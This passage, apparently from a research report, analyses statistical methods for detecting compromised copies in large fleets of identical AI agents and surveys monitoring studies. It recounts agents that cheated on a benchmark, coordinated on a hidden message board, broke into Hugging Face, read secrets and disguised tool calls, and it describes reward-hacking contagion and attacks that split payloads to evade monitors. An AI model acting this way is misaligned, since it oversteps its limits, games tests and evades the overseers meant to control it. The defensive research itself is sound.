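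Higher criticism still works with a corrected alarm level, but it needs more data. In Hall and Jin's simulations with about 65,000 scores, the test missed 10% of signals at κ = 0.2 and 41% at κ = 0.4, with false-alarm rates of 2% to 3%. With about a million scores, it missed at most 2%. Correlation over short distances has little effect.

The maximum is less sensitive to dependence. In the limit, it detects the same signals as it would with independent scores, if the correlation between distant scores fades to zero. A test based on differences between neighbouring scores can do much better than either, because the shared noise cancels and even a very small shift in a single score can stand out. However, the operator may need to know a lot about how the scores depend on one another. These theorems do not cover a component that affects the whole fleet equally, because the correlation it creates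 does not fade with distance.

Correlation can even make detection easier. In the extreme case, perfectly correlated noise adds the same number to every score, and the operator can subtract it. *Innovated Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Signals in Correlated Noise* (Hall and Jin, 2010) shows that independent noise is the hardest case if the correlations are known and the test takes them into account. Standard higher criticism ignores them, because its result does not depend on which instance produced which score.

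In the one-factor model, removing F leaves noise with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ), so each compromised copy's shift grows relative to the noise by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ). The gain is 0.5% at ρ = 0.01 and 83% at ρ = 0.7. The sum test cannot benefit, because subtracting the fleet's average also removes the total it measures.

### How strongly agents' errors are correlated

Software engineers encountered a similar problem decades before language models. To make a critical program more reliable, they can have several teams write it separately and take a vote among the versions' outputs. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a small anti-missile program without discussing it with one another. In 1984, the researchers ran a million tests on each version. More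 than one version failed on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times as many as expected from the individual failure rates if failures were independent. Four of the programmers had separately assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds.

Knight and Leveson caution that their result comes from a single application. Still, if separately written programs share errors, copies with identical weights should share many more.

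*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested a market in which ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The errors of honest copies had an average correlation of 0.70, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent ones. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy. Increasing the number of copies from 5 to 40 did not improve accuracy, and the effective number of independent copies stayed between 1.41 and 1.48. The formula predicts this, since 1/0.7 is 1.43. The copies could all see the market price, which may have contributed to the correlation, but copies of the same model that answered alone still had a correlation of 0.59.

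Begin and colleagues tested two possible causes of the high correlation, the temperature and the model's training:

| Change | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Preference training of Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Preference training of Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 |

At a temperature of 1.5, the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped to 62%. Fortuna and Bertalanič warn against treating a lower correlation as a sign of diversity, because making each copy noisier reduces the correlation without reducing the shared error. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour answers that raters prefer, is a standard step for chat models, so deployed fleets may have correlations closer to the higher figures.

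The experiment also included malicious agents instructed to work out the truth and bet against it. Their errors correlated at −0.33 with those of honest agents and at 0.34 with one another. This is encouraging for detection, because a compromised copy that breaks a strong shared pattern is easier to spot. However, the instructions made these agents err where honest ones tend to be right, whereas a copy hijacked to forward one user's email might answer every test question normally.

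Using different models reduces the correlation but does not remove it. In Begin and colleagues' tests of four model families, the average correlation was 0.68 within a model and 0.40 between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Models acting as judges also overrated less accurate models, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. A monitor built on a different language model may therefore still make some of the same errors as the fleet.

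### From shared questions to separate tasks

An operator should not use 0.7 or 0.9 for its fleet's ρ. Those correlations are for wrong answers to questions that every copy received, while anomaly scores in a working fleet mostly come from different tasks. If customers bring tasks independently from an unchanging mix, one copy getting a hard task does not change the probability that another copy gets one, and the scores are independent.

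In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) shows that pooling one model's reports on a shared input can produce badly overconfident estimates. When the model read the same document repeatedly, the errors in its reports had a correlation of 0.72. A method that treated 32 such reports as independent gave ranges that contained the true value only 26% of the time, down from 94% with a single report. Spreading the same number of reports over 16 separate documents eliminated this drop.

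A small overlap between tasks is enough to matter in a large fleet. Suppose a fraction s of each copy's tasks is common to the whole fleet, and flags on a common task have a correlation of r between copies. If flags on all other tasks are independent, the correlation between total scores is

ρ = s·r

With three common tasks out of 300 and r = 0.7, ρ is 0.007, and 10,000 copies count as about 141 independent copies. Flags are much rarer than wrong answers, so the true r could be quite different. A popular web page that many agents read on the same day could create this overlap, as could a routine task the operator schedules on every copy.

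The operator may not be able to recognise such an overlap from the alarms alone. Bara proves that one cannot, in general, tell from the content of reports whether they are separate pieces of evidence or repetitions of one. Fifty similar alarms could come from fifty hijacked copies or from one strange but harmless document that fifty normal copies opened. The operator needs a record of what each copy read to distinguish these cases.

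## When compromise spreads or reaches every copy at once

An operator can remove drift that all copies share by subtracting the fleet's median anomaly score from each copy's score, but this works only while most copies are normal. Tests for rare deviants also assume that copies are compromised independently of one another. Both assumptions can fail when one attack exploits a weakness that all the copies share, or when copies that exchange messages or files pass bad behaviour to one another.

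### One attack, many copies

The first problem can be modelled with a shared attack variable A. In any given period, A is 1 if an attacker has an attack that works on the model, and 0 otherwise. If A is 1, the attack reaches each copy with probability r and then succeeds with probability s. Writing a for the probability that A is 1, the chance that a given copy is compromised is

π = a·r·s

and the correlation between the fates of two copies is

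r·s·(1 − a)/(1 − π)

Suppose A is 1 in one period out of 100, and the attack then compromises half the fleet. In a fleet of 10,000, the average number of compromised copies is 50, as in the running example. If copies were compromised independently, the number would nearly always be between 30 and 70. Here it is 0 in 99 periods and about 5,000 in the other. The correlation is 0.50.

In the bad period, the number of flags doubles from 30,000 to 60,000, as it would in a healthy fleet whose flag rate had drifted from 1% to 2%. The variance of the flag counts across copies can distinguish the two cases, because it would be about 15 if half the copies were compromised but only about 6 if every copy had drifted equally. If the attack takes over every copy, this difference disappears.

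An attack can reach every copy at once without any contact between them. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* gives the example of a code repository or popular website that many agents use, where a single backdoor trigger could affect all of them. A trigger can also be a date, as in the sleeper-agent experiment, so the whole fleet could change its behaviour at midnight on that date.

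### Copies that influence one another

Contagion takes longer. In the simplest model, each compromised copy passes the compromise on at a rate of β per task, but only contacts with normal copies matter. If f is the compromised share of the fleet and t is the number of tasks each copy has completed, then

df/dt = β·f·(1 − f)

ln[f/(1 − f)] = ln[f₀/(1 − f₀)] + βt

where f₀ is the share at the start. While f is small, it doubles every (ln 2)/β tasks. Starting from 50 copies in 10,000, it takes about 6 doubling times to reach a quarter of the fleet and 7.6 to reach half.

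Subtracting the median gradually stops working between these two levels. In the running example, the median rises from three flags to four by the time a quarter of the copies are compromised, and once more than half are compromised, the normal copies stand out instead. The next table shows how soon a fleet reaches these levels.

| How the compromise reaches copies | Tasks per copy until a quarter are compromised | Tasks per copy until half are compromised |
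|---|---|---|
| A date activates a backdoor in every copy | 0 | 0 |
| Each copy has a 1% chance per task of reading a malicious page | 29 | 69 |
| Contagion from 50 copies, doubling every 30 tasks | About 180 | About 230 |
| Contagion from 50 copies, doubling every 300 tasks | About 1,800 | About 2,300 |

The pooled tests in the running example used 300 tasks from each compromised copy. In the first three rows, half the fleet is compromised before that much evidence exists.

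An operator can react faster by counting only flags from recent tasks. If contagion doubles every 30 tasks, the fleet's total flag count over the latest 30 tasks is about four standard deviations above normal when 500 copies are compromised. That leaves nearly 130 tasks before half the fleet is compromised. But a drift in the flag rate from 1% to 1.07% would raise the total just as much.

Real copies can also recover, for example when a session ends or the operator resets it. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, adapt a standard model of epidemics to agent sessions. A session may start misbehaving without any attacker, and even if the probability is one in a million per task, a fleet that completes 3 million tasks has a 95% chance of at least one such case. What happens next depends on the reproduction number

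R₀ = d·q

where d is the average number of sessions to which a compromised session passes its work before it recovers, and q is the probability that a recipient adopts the bad behaviour. With four handovers and a 20% chance of adoption, R₀ is 0.8, and an outbreak involves 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 sessions on average, including the first. With a 30% chance, R₀ is 1.2, and the outbreak may spread through much of the fleet.

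If recovered sessions can be compromised again, an outbreak with R₀ above 1 settles at the level where each compromised session produces exactly one replacement. Only a fraction 1 − f of its contacts are still normal, so R₀(1 − f) = 1 and

f = 1 − 1/R₀

At R₀ = 1.2, the compromised share of the fleet settles at 17%, so subtracting the fleet's median keeps working indefinitely. Above R₀ = 2, more than half the fleet stays compromised.

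Wu and colleagues tested how readily agents adopt bad behaviour by telling them to continue 20 half-finished jobs in which a previous agent was about to take a prohibited action. Depending on the model, the agents took that action in 40% to 95% of the jobs, compared with 0% to 5% of ordinary tasks. If every agent that did so also passed the plan on, an average of 2.5 handovers per agent would bring R₀ to 1 for the most resistant model. However, the experiment did not measure whether agents pass such plans on, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading R₀ directly from its results.

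Other experiments suggest that contagion is easier to stop. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) starts with a team of six coding agents, one of which was instructed to spread an idea to the rest. Harmful ideas spread less well than benign ones, and a short warning in the agents' standing instructions made them almost immune. Susceptibility also varied by model. For instance, an ideology of AI supremacy took hold among agents built on Gemini 3 Flash but not among those built on GPT-5.4. A fleet that runs a single model lacks this variation, so it may resist an idea almost entirely or have hardly any resistant copies to slow its spread.

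### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they shared a server for installing software, and some found a way to leave messages on it.

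METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of these agents ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards.

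These agents were trying to cheat on their tests. They were not compromised copies in the strict sense, because nobody had backdoored the models and no outsider had jailbroken the agents. But the pattern for a pooled test to detect is the same as in an attack, with many copies of one model starting to misbehave together.

Shared susceptibility and contagion both seem to have contributed. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among these. Apparently impossible tasks therefore acted as a common trigger. The board then gave the stuck agents a way to influence one another. METR counted 53 agents on it three hours after the first message and 76 after six hours. Simple contagion doesn't fit these figures well, because growth slowed sharply while nearly all the agents had yet to join, probably because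 few of the others were looking for a way to cheat. Anderson cautions that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already misbehaving, which makes it hard to tell how strongly the board changed their behaviour.

The attack spread faster among agents that were already on the board. On 11 July, after one agent reported a breakthrough, the share of the board's users taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. An operator that compared these agents only with one another would have mistaken the attack for normal behaviour. Comparing them with all the agents in the test would have worked better, because the board's users were well under a tenth of the total.

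OpenAI describes three alerts:

| Date | What set off the alert | How responders read it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Scanning of the internal network | An evaluation was using the software server as a message board and a route into the network | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
| 5 July | The software server failed after heavy use by agents | Someone had gained administrator-level control of the server | They took it offline and rebuilt it with new restrictions; cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
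| 19 July | Unusual requests involving identities and permissions | Models were behaving unexpectedly in an evaluation, with no known link to Hugging Face | They stopped the evaluation and found evidence of the link the next day |

The intrusion into Hugging Face happened between 11 and 13 July, after the second alert and before the third. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents might be responsible. Responders had noticed the message board in June, but even after the second alert, those leading incident response did not realise that communication between agents was significant. Counting the agents that had contacted the server in unusual ways might have revealed the wider pattern, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

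OpenAI has since expanded a monitoring system that reads agents' written reasoning, and says the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made that judgement already knowing about the incident, so it is weaker evidence than a detection in live use. Waiting for agents to report one another would not have helped. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

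### How cheating spreads in experiments

Contagion is hard to distinguish from a common cause in incidents, but an experiment can separate them by varying what each agent sees. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions prohibited code tailored to the tests. Honest agents could still submit correct code or report the fault.

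Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and only 7% of its agents cheated when they worked alone. When agents worked in teams and could see their teammates' earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left it in the shared record, 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated. Shutting down the first compromised copy may therefore not stop the spread if other copies can still read its work.

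Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid set up one agent in each network to cheat and 64 to be honest. The submissions were not labelled as accepted or rejected by the system. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. If growth had continued as the simple contagion model predicts, about half would have been cheating after two more rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

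When the honest agents posted warnings, only 12% cheated after three rounds. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Even in the susceptible model, all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the rates may be quite different for other kinds of misbehaviour.

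### Keeping the reference out of reach

A trusted reference is useful only if the fleet cannot influence it, so no agent should be able to alter stored past scores. A trusted copy should have its own network, memory and credentials, and should not read the messages or documents that may have compromised the others.

In the Hugging Face incident, agents read 956 stored secrets on 19 July, according to OpenAI, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. METR found that agents had disguised what tool calls did in about 7% of the transcripts. These were small trials, but more extensive tampering could corrupt any anomaly score that relies on the same records.

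Running agents' code in separate containers, which are closed environments, does not always isolate the agents from each other. Wu and colleagues examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents and found that one widely used tool put supposedly separate runs on a common network, so a program in one run could read data from another. The operator therefore has to check which connections are possible, including ones it did not intend.

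The monitor should also be a different model from the fleet, ideally from a different family, as Anderson recommends, because an idea that misleads the fleet might mislead a monitor with the same weights. METR's investigators had this problem when they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that its analysis was deliberately misleading.

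### Looking for clusters

Contagion leaves a trace that uniform drift does not, because compromised copies tend to have been in contact with one another. Suppose each of the 10,000 copies in the running example has exchanged messages with six others, which makes 30,000 pairs. In a healthy fleet, about 36 copies collect nine or more flags. If they are scattered at random, the expected number of pairs in which both copies are above the threshold is

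30,000 × (36/10,000) × (35/9,999) ≈ 0.4

Suppose 50 copies are compromised and all but the first were compromised through a contact. They form at least 49 pairs of contacts. Once every compromised copy has completed 300 tasks since its takeover, each has a 55% chance of reaching nine flags, so both members of a pair do so about 30% of the time, or in about 15 pairs.

To test whether high-scoring copies are in contact with each other more often than chance would predict, the operator can reassign the high scores to copies at random many times and count the pairs of high-scoring copies in contact each time. With 63 high-scoring copies, the average is 1.2 pairs, and five or more occur in less than 1% of shuffles. A drift that affects every copy equally produces more high scores but doesn't make high-scoring copies more likely to be in contact, so this test should still work when the sum test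 does not.

A common cause can still look like contagion in this test. Copies that work for the same customer exchange messages and also receive similar tasks, so the operator should shuffle only among copies with similar work. Timing can also help distinguish the two. If a harmless but strange document caused the high scores, each copy's score should rise when that copy opens the document. In contagion, a copy's score should rise after contact with a copy that was already misbehaving. A monitor that links transcripts from several copies could check their messages for the same sequence.

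The operator also needs to know which copies were in contact with each other. In the OpenAI test, a list of official teams would not have included the message board, but the shared server's logs recorded activity by agents that were supposed to be working alone.

### When the whole fleet's scores rise

Most fleet-wide rises are probably harmless drift, but an operator that automatically removes them all may miss the attacks that compromise the most copies. It can look for differences between the possible causes:

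| Cause | Which scores rise | When they rise |
|---|---|---|
| New software | Those of copies with the new version | When the version is installed |
| Change in users' tasks | Those of copies that receive the new kind of task | As the mix of tasks changes |
| Shared trigger | Those of copies that receive the trigger | When each copy receives it, possibly all at once |
| Contagion | Those of a few copies, then those of their contacts | Slowly at first, then faster |

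To test the first explanation, operators can withdraw a software update from a random part of the fleet. If scores fall there and stay high elsewhere, the update is probably responsible, although that update could contain the malicious instruction. Operators can also give a trusted copy a sample of recent tasks, without outside documents or messages, to test whether the tasks alone explain the rise. Like replay, this check misses a backdoor that the trusted copy shares.

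Such checks take time, and the operator has to decide what the fleet should do meanwhile. Under OpenAI's new procedure for the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing a fleet that serves customers would be more disruptive than pausing a test, so the fleet's operator might first cut off communication between copies and block their riskiest tools.

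## What experiments on language-model agents have shown

No published experiment appears to have tested pooling on a fleet like the hypothetical one, in which 10,000 identical copies do separate work and a few are compromised. The closest experiments combine evidence from different users' conversations, from batches of prompts, or from small groups of agents working on the same question. In several, combined evidence worked better than evidence from one agent at a time, but the gains often depend on conditions that an ordinary fleet lacks.

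### Suspicious conversations that resemble one another

An attacker can spread a harmful project over many accounts, so that each conversation contains only an innocent-looking part. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that looks for such projects by comparing conversations across accounts. The model in these conversations is often doing harmless-looking jobs for a malicious customer, so it is not compromised in the strict sense. The statistical problem is still similar to detecting compromised copies of a model, because a few sessions contain weak evidence and most are normal.

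The system handles each new request in four steps:

1. A standard monitor, which is itself a language model, reads the conversation and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. Another model converts the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content.
3. The software compares the embedding with the average embedding of each existing cluster. It adds the conversation to the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
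4. Within the cluster, the software drops duplicates and adds up the k highest suspicion scores. If the sum exceeds a threshold, and at least k earlier conversations were somewhat suspicious individually, a cross-context monitor reads the new conversation together with the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to refuse the request. A new conversation that is suspicious enough by itself also triggers this review.

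Comparing a request with cluster averages is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation, and about 99% of the traffic had negligible extra delay.

The sum of the k highest scores is a compromise between the maximum test and the sum test. It leaves out most unremarkable conversations, whose noise would hide the signal in an ordinary sum, but it still rises when several conversations are moderately suspicious.

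Brown and colleagues hid 50 attacks in records of ordinary coding and web agents, and repeated this with five different samples of normal traffic. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any part of it.

| Normal conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Share of normal conversations refused | Share of attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 2.72% | 75.0% |
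| 10 | Clusters | 2.35% to 3.09% | 81.1% to 87.2% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 1.47% | 55% |
| 100 | Clusters | 1.47% | 65.8% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 9.01% | 85% |
| 100 | Clusters | 4.30% | 85% |

The clustering monitor also intervened earlier. With 100 normal conversations per harmful one, its delay by the study's measure was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for the standard monitor.

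Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as normal traffic grows. The table does not show how fast, because the false-alarm rates differ between the two traffic levels. The advantage likely narrows in part because larger clusters produce more high scores by chance. In the hypothetical fleet, the five highest flag counts in a healthy cluster of 100 copies total about 35 on average. In a healthy cluster of 1,000, they total about 45, the same as the average for five compromised copies.

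Even the lowest of these false-alarm rates is high for a fleet. In a sample of 27,200 normal conversations and 272 harmful ones, a false-alarm rate of 1.47% means the monitor would refuse something in about 400 of the normal conversations.

Six people with full access to the monitor then spent two months attacking it. They found that renaming files or changing the vocabulary could spread one attack over several clusters, and that ambiguous conversations could remain in a cluster and cause false alarms. The final version therefore checks several related clusters and keeps only the most suspicious evidence. In 644 sessions, the attackers also targeted the cross-context monitor by planting fake approvals and fake monitor results for it to read. The system caught 82% of these sessions.

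The exercise also bears directly on compromised copies, because pooling evidence across sessions helped the monitor catch ordinary jailbreaks. Attackers reused variants of the same jailbreak in different sessions and under different user names, and the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flag rate rose at first but leveled off after a few thousand tokens, so the extra evidence came from other sessions.

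An operator could use this method on a large fleet, since it doesn't require copies to do the same work. If one malicious web page hijacks 50 copies, their transcripts will probably be similar enough to form a cluster. Transcripts from normal copies that all read the same strange but harmless page will probably form one too.

### Testing a whole batch of prompts

An operator can also test whether a batch of prompts as a whole differs from normal ones, rather than sorting conversations into clusters. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* applies such a test to a model's activations. The test requires a reference batch without attacks, but no examples of attacks. It produces an anomaly score for the batch and a set of features, or patterns in the activations, that account for the difference.

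The main difficulty is dilution. If a fraction ε of the batch consists of attacks, the MMD statistic from Model Equality Testing shrinks to

MMD(batch) = ε² × MMD(attacks alone)

because mixing in normal prompts moves the batch's average only a fraction ε of the way towards the attacks, and MMD measures the square of that distance. With 50 attack prompts in 10,000, ε is 0.5% and the statistic is 40,000 times smaller than for attacks alone. The same effect may help to explain why neither test in *API-TAIL* detected substitutions of 10%.

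An adaptive test can do better by concentrating on the features that best separate the batches. Suppose a feature appears in half of all attack prompts and in one normal prompt in 10,000. A batch of 10,000 prompts with 50 attacks would contain the feature about 26 times, compared with once in a normal batch. The operator must find such a feature among thousands of candidates. Some of these will differ between any two batches by chance, so the test has to correct for the number of candidates it examines.

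On a dataset of jailbreaks for Llama 3, the adaptive test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests, though the abstract gives no figure for the improvement. The features also revealed two groups of jailbreaks, direct requests and requests wrapped in scaffolding, that lie in almost perpendicular directions in activation space. A monitor that tracks a single direction could therefore miss one of the groups. Both directions also appear in normal prompts, so a harmless change in how users phrase their requests might raise the score.

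This approach suits identical copies well because their activations share one coordinate system and the operator can put prompts from the whole fleet in one batch. But it tests prompts rather than copies, so to identify copies that may be compromised, the operator would have to find the prompts with the telltale feature and trace them to the sessions that received them. Like any calibration set, the reference batch must also match current traffic.

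### Agents that answer the same question

Research on detecting malicious agents has mostly used small teams whose members discuss one task. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, score each agent by how little its reply resembles those of the others:

score of agent i = −(average similarity between i and all agents)

A neural network first combines the embedding of each agent's reply with those of its contacts' replies and the team average. The researchers trained it only on normal conversations, adding random noise to some embeddings to imitate malicious agents.

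Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, compare each agent with the team's average instead. Their method, XG-Guard, examines individual tokens as well as whole replies, because a malicious instruction may take up only a few words. AcMAS, from Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, uses the activations of the last layer at the end of each reply. If h is an agent's list of activations and μ is an average over normal runs, both adjusted for length, the score is

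δ = 1 − (similarity between h and μ)

and the method flags an agent when δ exceeds 0.12.

| | BlindGuard | XG-Guard | AcMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares each agent with | Every other agent in the team | The team's average | An average of normal runs, sometimes updated from the team |
| Compromised agents | Three per team | Three per team | Up to 40%, in teams of 8 to 80 |
| AUROC | 0.60 to 0.94 | 0.87 to 1.00 | 0.98 to 0.99 |
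| False alarms | Flags three agents every time | Flags three agents every time | 4% to 7% of normal agents |

Miao and colleagues also tested BlindGuard on larger teams. With 20 agents, it reduced the attack success rate after three rounds of discussion from 29.5% to 5.6%. With 50 agents, three of them (6%) compromised, it reduced the rate from 20.9% to 3.8%. Detection became much worse when the researchers removed information about the rest of the team, which is direct evidence that comparing agents can help.

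In their main tests, BlindGuard and XG-Guard always flag exactly three agents because the researchers knew that three were compromised. These tests measure how well the methods identify the compromised agents, but not whether they can tell that a team has any. In a team with none, all three flagged agents would be false alarms. Miao and colleagues also tested a fixed threshold, which doesn't require knowing the number of compromised agents. In one arrangement of the team, 16% of attacks succeeded with the fixed threshold, compared with 9% when the number was known.

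Comparing replies makes sense here because every agent is answering the same question. Even so, BlindGuard flagged normal agents that solved a probability problem in an unusual style, and missed malicious ones that stayed on topic and added plausible caveats. In a fleet, one copy may be debugging software while another translates a letter, so most differences between their replies are innocent. Xu and colleagues tested BlindGuard against their own method. On teams that worked in common rounds, BlindGuard's AUROC was about 0.80. On teams whose members had separate roles and worked at different times, which are more like a fleet, it was between 0.50 and 0.55.

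XG-Guard's results show that combining two anomaly scores can make detection worse. For attacks that came through tools, the score for whole replies had an AUROC of 0.91. Averaging it with the token score reduced this to 0.48, about the same as guessing. Pan and colleagues explain that a few suspicious tokens can pull the team's average towards the attack, so that normal agents appear to deviate from it. They weight the token score by its covariance with the reply score, which makes the weight negative when the two scores rank agents in opposite orders. This weighting raised the AUROC to 0.99. Fifty compromised copies would hardly move the average of 10,000, but the same problem could arise in small groups of copies or late in an outbreak.

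The activation method comes closest to what an operator of identical copies could use, and it has the best results, but it is unclear how much of its success comes from comparing agents. When agents worked in rounds, the method updated μ after each round using the agents it had classified as normal. On one dataset, this raised precision (the share of flagged agents that are compromised) from 0.85 to 0.96 and recall (the share of compromised agents that are flagged) from 0.89 to 0.95. But when agents worked at different times, the method kept μ fixed and still reached a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.93 on the same dataset.

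The compromised agents may also have been unusually easy to recognise. In Xu and colleagues' example of a memory attack, normal agents are told to work out the answer with their peers, while compromised agents are told to convince the others. Activations at the end of a reply reflect the whole context, including those instructions. A customer's agent compromised by a malicious document keeps its original instructions, so its activations might differ less from those of a normal agent.

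The method failed completely when the task changed. With μ calculated from 100 runs on common-sense questions, it flagged every normal agent that was using tools. It still flagged all of them after the researchers mixed in 100 normal runs with tools, and false alarms fell to 7% only when they mixed in 300. Xu and colleagues say that recalculating μ from only the new kind of task would take 50 to 100 runs. An operator that keeps a separate baseline for each kind of task would also need a way to tell which one applies.

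High precision in these teams also depends on how common compromise is. In the hypothetical fleet, a detector with 95% recall and 5% false alarms would flag about 48 compromised copies and 498 normal ones, so its precision would be 9%. Counting the flags would not help much either, because a total of about 545 is only two standard deviations above the usual 500, even if the copies err independently. The operator would have to raise the threshold until the detector flagged perhaps one normal copy in 10,000. Teams of at most 80 agents provide little evidence about how the method performs at such a threshold.

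### Harm that no single score contains

All these methods assume that a compromised agent looks at least slightly unusual. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (Hu and Wang, 2026) studies attacks that violate this assumption. Three agents each produce a harmless-looking fragment, and the fragments become a malicious program only when a final agent combines them.

They prove a limit for any monitor that reads one fragment at a time. Let ε be the total variation distance between normal and malicious fragments as the monitor sees them, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Then

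detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ ε

In the hypothetical fleet, the difference for one task is only 2%, but it adds up over many tasks and copies. If ε is zero, each fragment's score has the same distribution whether or not there is an attack, so adding up independent scores does not help detect one.

The fragments can still be related to one another. Suppose two copies each write a random digit, and in an attack the two digits always add up to nine. Each digit is useless as evidence by itself, because it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9 with or without an attack. Someone who reads both digits can detect the attack quickly, because three such pairs in a row would occur by chance only once in 1,000 times. But if a monitor gives every digit the same suspicion score, no test on the scores can recover the relation between the digits, so the operator has to pool the content.

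Hu and Wang found the same pattern. When the fragments carried no visible clue, monitors that read them one at a time performed at chance. A monitor that read the combined output had an average AUROC of 0.87, although the researchers had trained it only on normal outputs and tested it on encodings of the program that it had not seen. If its scores for normal outputs and for attacks followed bell curves of equal width, it would catch about a quarter of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate.

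Reading everything was not enough in the hardest case, which used a disguise made of ordinary words. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, Hu and Wang counted how many of 50 attacks each monitor blocked:

| What the monitor used | Attacks blocked, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Each fragment separately | 0 |
| All fragments, still disguised | 0 |
| All fragments, after trying standard decoders | 0 |
| Reconstructions suggested by a language model | 6 |
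| The full run, read by a trained detector of prompt injection | 10 |
| The combined output, decoded with knowledge of the disguise | 50 |

An operator would not normally know the disguise, so Hu and Wang present the last result as an upper limit. The monitor with an AUROC of 0.87 relied on the combined text looking like a program. When normal agents were writing realistic code, it scored their work as more suspicious than the attack. When the hidden payload was a harmful instruction in plain English, its AUROC was 0.41, worse than guessing.

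A single observation can be enough when the fragments do leave a trace. In *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026) studied a related attack with encrypted fragments, which look like long strings of random characters. They recorded 2,082 runs with five models, including 428 successful attacks. A detector that read each run as it unfolded caught 99.5% of those attacks, typically with twelve steps left, and raised false alarms on about 1% of runs without fragments. A detector given only the latest observation caught just as many. Earlier steps helped only when the researchers hid the length of the suspicious text.

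Pooling scores should still be enough to detect most attacks on separate copies, because a hijacked copy that forwards a user's email does the harm alone and its own log contains the evidence. If an attacker deliberately divides the work between copies, however, the evidence appears only when their logs are read together. Brown and colleagues use scores to choose which clusters to examine and content to make the final decision. This reduces the amount of content to review, but fragments that all receive low suspicion scores might never trigger a review. Pooling content also means reading different customers' conversations together, which privacy rules may restrict.

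### The missing fleet experiment

An experiment on the original problem would plant compromised copies among thousands of identical ones working on separate tasks, and compare pooled tests with single-copy tests. It would also have to measure how strongly the scores of normal copies are correlated. None of the experiments above does this. The Hugging Face incident involved tens of thousands of agents, but it was not an experiment comparing the two kinds of test.

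Results from small teams can't be extrapolated to large fleets, because the correlation that matters most is too weak to detect in small teams. A correlation of ρ = 0.001 is enough to ruin the sum test in a fleet of 10,000. A correlation of ρ multiplies the variance of the total score of N copies by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, and the next table gives this factor at ρ = 0.001 for experiments of different sizes.

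| Number of copies | Variance of the total, relative to independent copies |
|---|---|
| 80 | 1.08 |
| 500 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 11 |

An estimate of the variance from 30 periods has a standard error of about 26%. With 80 copies, the largest team in these experiments, the correlation would be too weak to distinguish from that error. With 500 copies it would be barely noticeable, and with 10,000 it would be obvious.

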